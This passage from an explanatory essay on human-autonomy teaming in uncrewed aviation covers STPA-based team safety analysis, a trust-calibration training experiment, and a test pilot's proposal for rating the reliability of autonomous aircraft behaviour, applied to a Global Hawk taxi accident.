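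The assistant made no significant difference to performance, workload, situation awareness or trust, although the pilots seemed to prefer having it. Ten pilots are too few to reveal a modest benefit, and their workload was already low. The experiment also can't show whether the previews helped, because pilots had them both with and without the assistant.

Rehearsing a plan in simulation extends the preview to the whole flight. The Global Hawk's planners had time for this, since the accident board's account, quoted by Williams in 2004, describes three to five weeks of writing and validating each plan, with ten days set aside for validation. Yet nobody validated the taxi commands on the contingency route. This is an easy omission, because a plan with 40 waypoints and three possible diversions from each has 120 alternative endings, and people short of time will check the main route first. Software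 can rehearse all 120 if it models the aircraft on the ground as well as in the air.

Even a well-designed procedure depends on someone performing the check at the right time. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues describe a computer simulation in which five small drones made 60 flights to deliver cookies. One drone's battery was weakening and would eventually hold too little energy to finish a flight. The researchers varied who held which information and when they checked it. No form of monitoring detected the weakening battery perfectly, and every form added work. Neogi and colleagues point out that delaying a task has immediate consequences, while a missed check usually goes unnoticed. Airlines' crew procedures explicitly require checks for this reason, and a handover checklist needs protected time for the same reason.

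### Looking for failures of the whole team

Designers can look for such problems before anyone flies. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a widely used method, starts with a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. Analysts then check each command for the four kinds of failure listed in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022). An operator or the software may give the command in the wrong context, fail to give it when it is needed, give it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or too short a time. Stopping the engine is safe on the runway but disastrous at 498 feet, so the analysis would lead designers to ask how the Fire Scout's software detects whether the aircraft is on the ground or in flight.

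Some accidents come from a combination of commands. At Überlingen, either aircraft could have descended safely if the other had climbed. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extends STPA to search for unsafe combinations, including gaps and overlaps in authority. If a pilot and an aircraft's software each have ten possible commands, and each command is either given or not, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. The method therefore groups similar combinations before examining them in detail. Applied to a team of crewed and unmanned aircraft, it found causes of accidents that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. This result is encouraging, but it is a single case reported by the method's inventor.

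Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, concentrate on the messages between person and machine. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw the person's and the machine's activities side by side. Each runs through a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.
2. Mark every point where one loop passes something to the other.
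3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each point.
4. Rewrite those failures in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list comes from two sets of questions. The first is about whether people will use the machine's output as its designers intended, or will misuse, abuse or ignore it. The second covers how accurate the output is, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same answer, whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the answer, how the machine handles uncertainty, and how well it performs at the limits of the conditions it was built for.

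Larwood and colleagues use the example of an invented airport where software recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. When an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly, the controller and the software both work out where to fit it in. The software may make a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. Tracing this failure forward, they find that the controller may start to ignore the software altogether, or may accept its recommendations without understanding them. They also trace it back and find that it could be caused by unusual data or by a landing order that keeps changing when the input changes slightly.

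The causes need different remedies. The software could warn the controller when conditions approach the limits of its design, though it may have trouble detecting when they do. Changing the recommendation only when the new order is clearly better would reduce the constant revisions. Supervisors could look for controllers who accept or reject nearly every recommendation.

Drawing on earlier research, Larwood and colleagues say that an operator's intent and a machine's goals can conflict where the two loops meet, producing unpredictable behaviour. Their example traces a different failure, but it could easily produce this conflict too. The software is designed to stop delays from spreading to other flights, while a controller dealing with an aircraft short of fuel wants to land it first, whatever the delay. An analyst who compared only the two proposed landing orders might call the software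 inaccurate, when it was designed for a different goal.

Observers of Norwegian military drone-swarm missions have seen misaligned intent, poor communications and confusion about roles. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* describes how analysts used another extension of STPA to turn these observations into design limits and simulator training.

### Two ways to train a team

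Training can address a machine's failures by changing how people communicate with it or what they expect from it. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in 30 three-person teams flying a simulated unmanned aircraft. Each team had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot. A researcher in another room played the pilot from a script, while the other two believed the pilot was a computer program.

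Ten teams received ordinary training. Ten received coordination training, in which the pilot asked for missing information after 20 seconds instead of 60 and sent its own information sooner. The last ten received calibration training, in which the researchers warned them that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, let them experience a delayed response, and encouraged them to keep trying.

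All the teams then flew five 40-minute missions, photographing 11 to 13 targets in each. From the second mission on, the researchers introduced two kinds of failure. In autonomy failures, the pilot misunderstood messages, applied the wrong settings or flew towards an enemy waypoint while claiming to be on course. In automation failures, the team lost displays, flight data or a communication channel.

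| Measure | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming autonomy failures | Better than ordinary training | No better than ordinary training |
| Overcoming automation failures | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Better than ordinary training | No significant difference |
| Sending information before anyone asks | More than both other groups, relative to requests | No significant difference from ordinary training |
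| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" at the end | No significant difference from ordinary training | Higher than both other groups |

Johnson and colleagues found that coordination training helped with autonomy failures, but neither coordination training nor calibration training helped with automation failures. They had expected coordination training to help with automation failures and calibration training to help with autonomy failures. They suggest that teams learned a useful routine but not how to improvise, for example by sending a message through a third person when a channel failed.

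The success of the prompting is consistent with a recent review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, which reports that teams with autonomous members coordinate less well than all-human teams, especially during unexpected events. This is partly because the machines don't anticipate what others need. A machine that requests missing information early may therefore improve the habits of the people it works with as well as its own work.

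The effect on trust is less clear. Trust held up better after calibration training when measured with a single question, but a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity showed no significant effect. Higher trust is also not necessarily better calibrated, and the trained teams did not handle the pilot's mistakes any better. However, they had little opportunity to act on their doubts because only the pilot could steer the aircraft.

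The experiment may have been too small to detect some effects. Each team faced three autonomy failures, so each group had only 30 chances to overcome one. The results also may not carry over to professional crews, because the participants were 18 to 33 years old and trained for little more than an hour.

### An aircraft that surprises its pilot

All this training assumes that people can recognise a failure, which becomes harder when the machine chooses its own actions. Major Greg Search, a test pilot and the first Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, describes this problem from experience with the YFQ-42A. In the first live flight of the programme's autonomy software on one of these aircraft, the task was to hold an altitude and airspeed inside a defined area, and the software had to work out which way to turn to stay inside.

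In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) recalls that the aircraft made "an inappropriate turn". He stepped in and commanded a heading that the team had planned in advance, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a mid-air collision. An expert on the software was on call throughout, but a combat pilot would not have that support.

Search suggests that operators will increasingly see behaviour that is "both correct and unexpected". Suppose an aircraft is patrolling an area and one corner becomes unavailable. A person would probably follow the new boundary, but the software might cut across to cover more ground. An operator who mistook this for a fault would reject a good solution.

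The older rule is that unexpected behaviour means a fault. It works well for conventional software, because a program that does something its designers never specified has probably gone wrong. Civil regulation has a similar basis. US rules for large aeroplanes require equipment behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous", and Neogi and colleagues note that such rules treat the aircraft as the pilot's tool. The older rule is also quick to apply, because the operator doesn't have to work out why the machine acted.

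Search's own intervention followed the older rule, and it was sensible. A test flight lost almost nothing when he took over, while a collision could have been fatal. A simple calculation shows when the newer approach makes sense. Let q be the probability that the surprising action is right, G the benefit lost by stopping a right action, and H the harm from allowing a wrong one. The operator should stop the action when:

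(1 − q) × H > q × G

In a test flight, where q is 0.9, H is 100 and G is 1, the left side is 10 and the right side is 0.9, so the operator should step in. If the aircraft may be saving another pilot by distracting an enemy, G might also be 100. The right side would then be 90, and the operator should let the aircraft continue. Neither rule is correct in every case, and the operator needs a decent estimate of q to choose between them.

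Search proposes a manual to supply such estimates. It would cover supervising autonomous aircraft in general, so the Air Force would not have to amend every aircraft's manual after each software update. He rejects an instruction to "expect the unexpected" as too vague, and thinks the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is the wrong place for such detail.

The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software, which may differ from how hard they are for people. Software trained for close air support in a rectangular area might switch to a strike mission more easily than to close air support in an area of a different shape. Simulators would show how reliably the software performs each task under different conditions. Search acknowledges that sensor data may be worse in combat than in training, and that a bug in the latest update can undo the benefit of any amount of practice.

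The rating would also depend on how much attention the operator can spare. Search says he could land only one aircraft at a time with a joystick but might manage hundreds patrolling fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to send only one command every five minutes, or 12 an hour. If a task needs 30 commands an hour, the manual should rate it as harder for an aircraft directed by that pilot than for one directed from a quiet ground station.

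The proposal addresses a gap, because an average reliability figure is little help when the task is unusual or the operator is busy. But nobody has yet shown that the ratings would be accurate enough to use in combat. Search describes only one surprise in detail, a turn he judged inappropriate, and that example doesn't show how often the software's surprises are right. Operators also need a boundary beyond which the older rule still applies. For example, they could judge an unexpected route on its merits while the aircraft stays inside its assigned area, and treat any departure from that area as a fault.

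### The taxi order, layer by layer

The table applies these measures to the Global Hawk's order to taxi at 155 knots.

| Layer | Would it catch the order? | New error it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed on the display | Yes, if the crew read it before ordering the taxi | The crew overlooks one more number on a crowded screen |
| Confirmation of risky commands | Only if the message includes the speed | The crew confirms from habit |
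| Expiry of old commands | No, because the order to taxi was new | A command the aircraft still needs lapses |
| Matched stations | No, because both would hold the same faulty plan | A wrong setting spreads to the second station |
| Read-back of the result | Yes, if it gives the speed and the turn | The crew trusts a prediction based on false data |
| Rehearsal in simulation | Yes, if it includes the contingency taxi route | The crew relies on a rehearsal of an older plan |
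| Safety analysis of the team | Probably, if analysts ask when a descent speed would be unsafe | Designers assume that the list of failures is complete |
| Training | Only if the station also shows the speed | Crews learn habits that no longer suit updated software |
| Search's manual | Perhaps, if it rates contingency taxiing as poorly tested | The crew excuses a fault as a clever solution |

The display and the read-back together add less protection than the table suggests, because a crew in a hurry is likely to skip both. Simulation before the flight adds more because it doesn't depend on the same people reading the same number at the same moment.

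Search's approach could make matters worse if crews applied it to the wrong aircraft. The Global Hawk followed stored rules, so a burst of speed on a taxiway was a reason to stop it at once. A crew trained to look for merit in unexpected behavior might have waited to work out why it had sped up.
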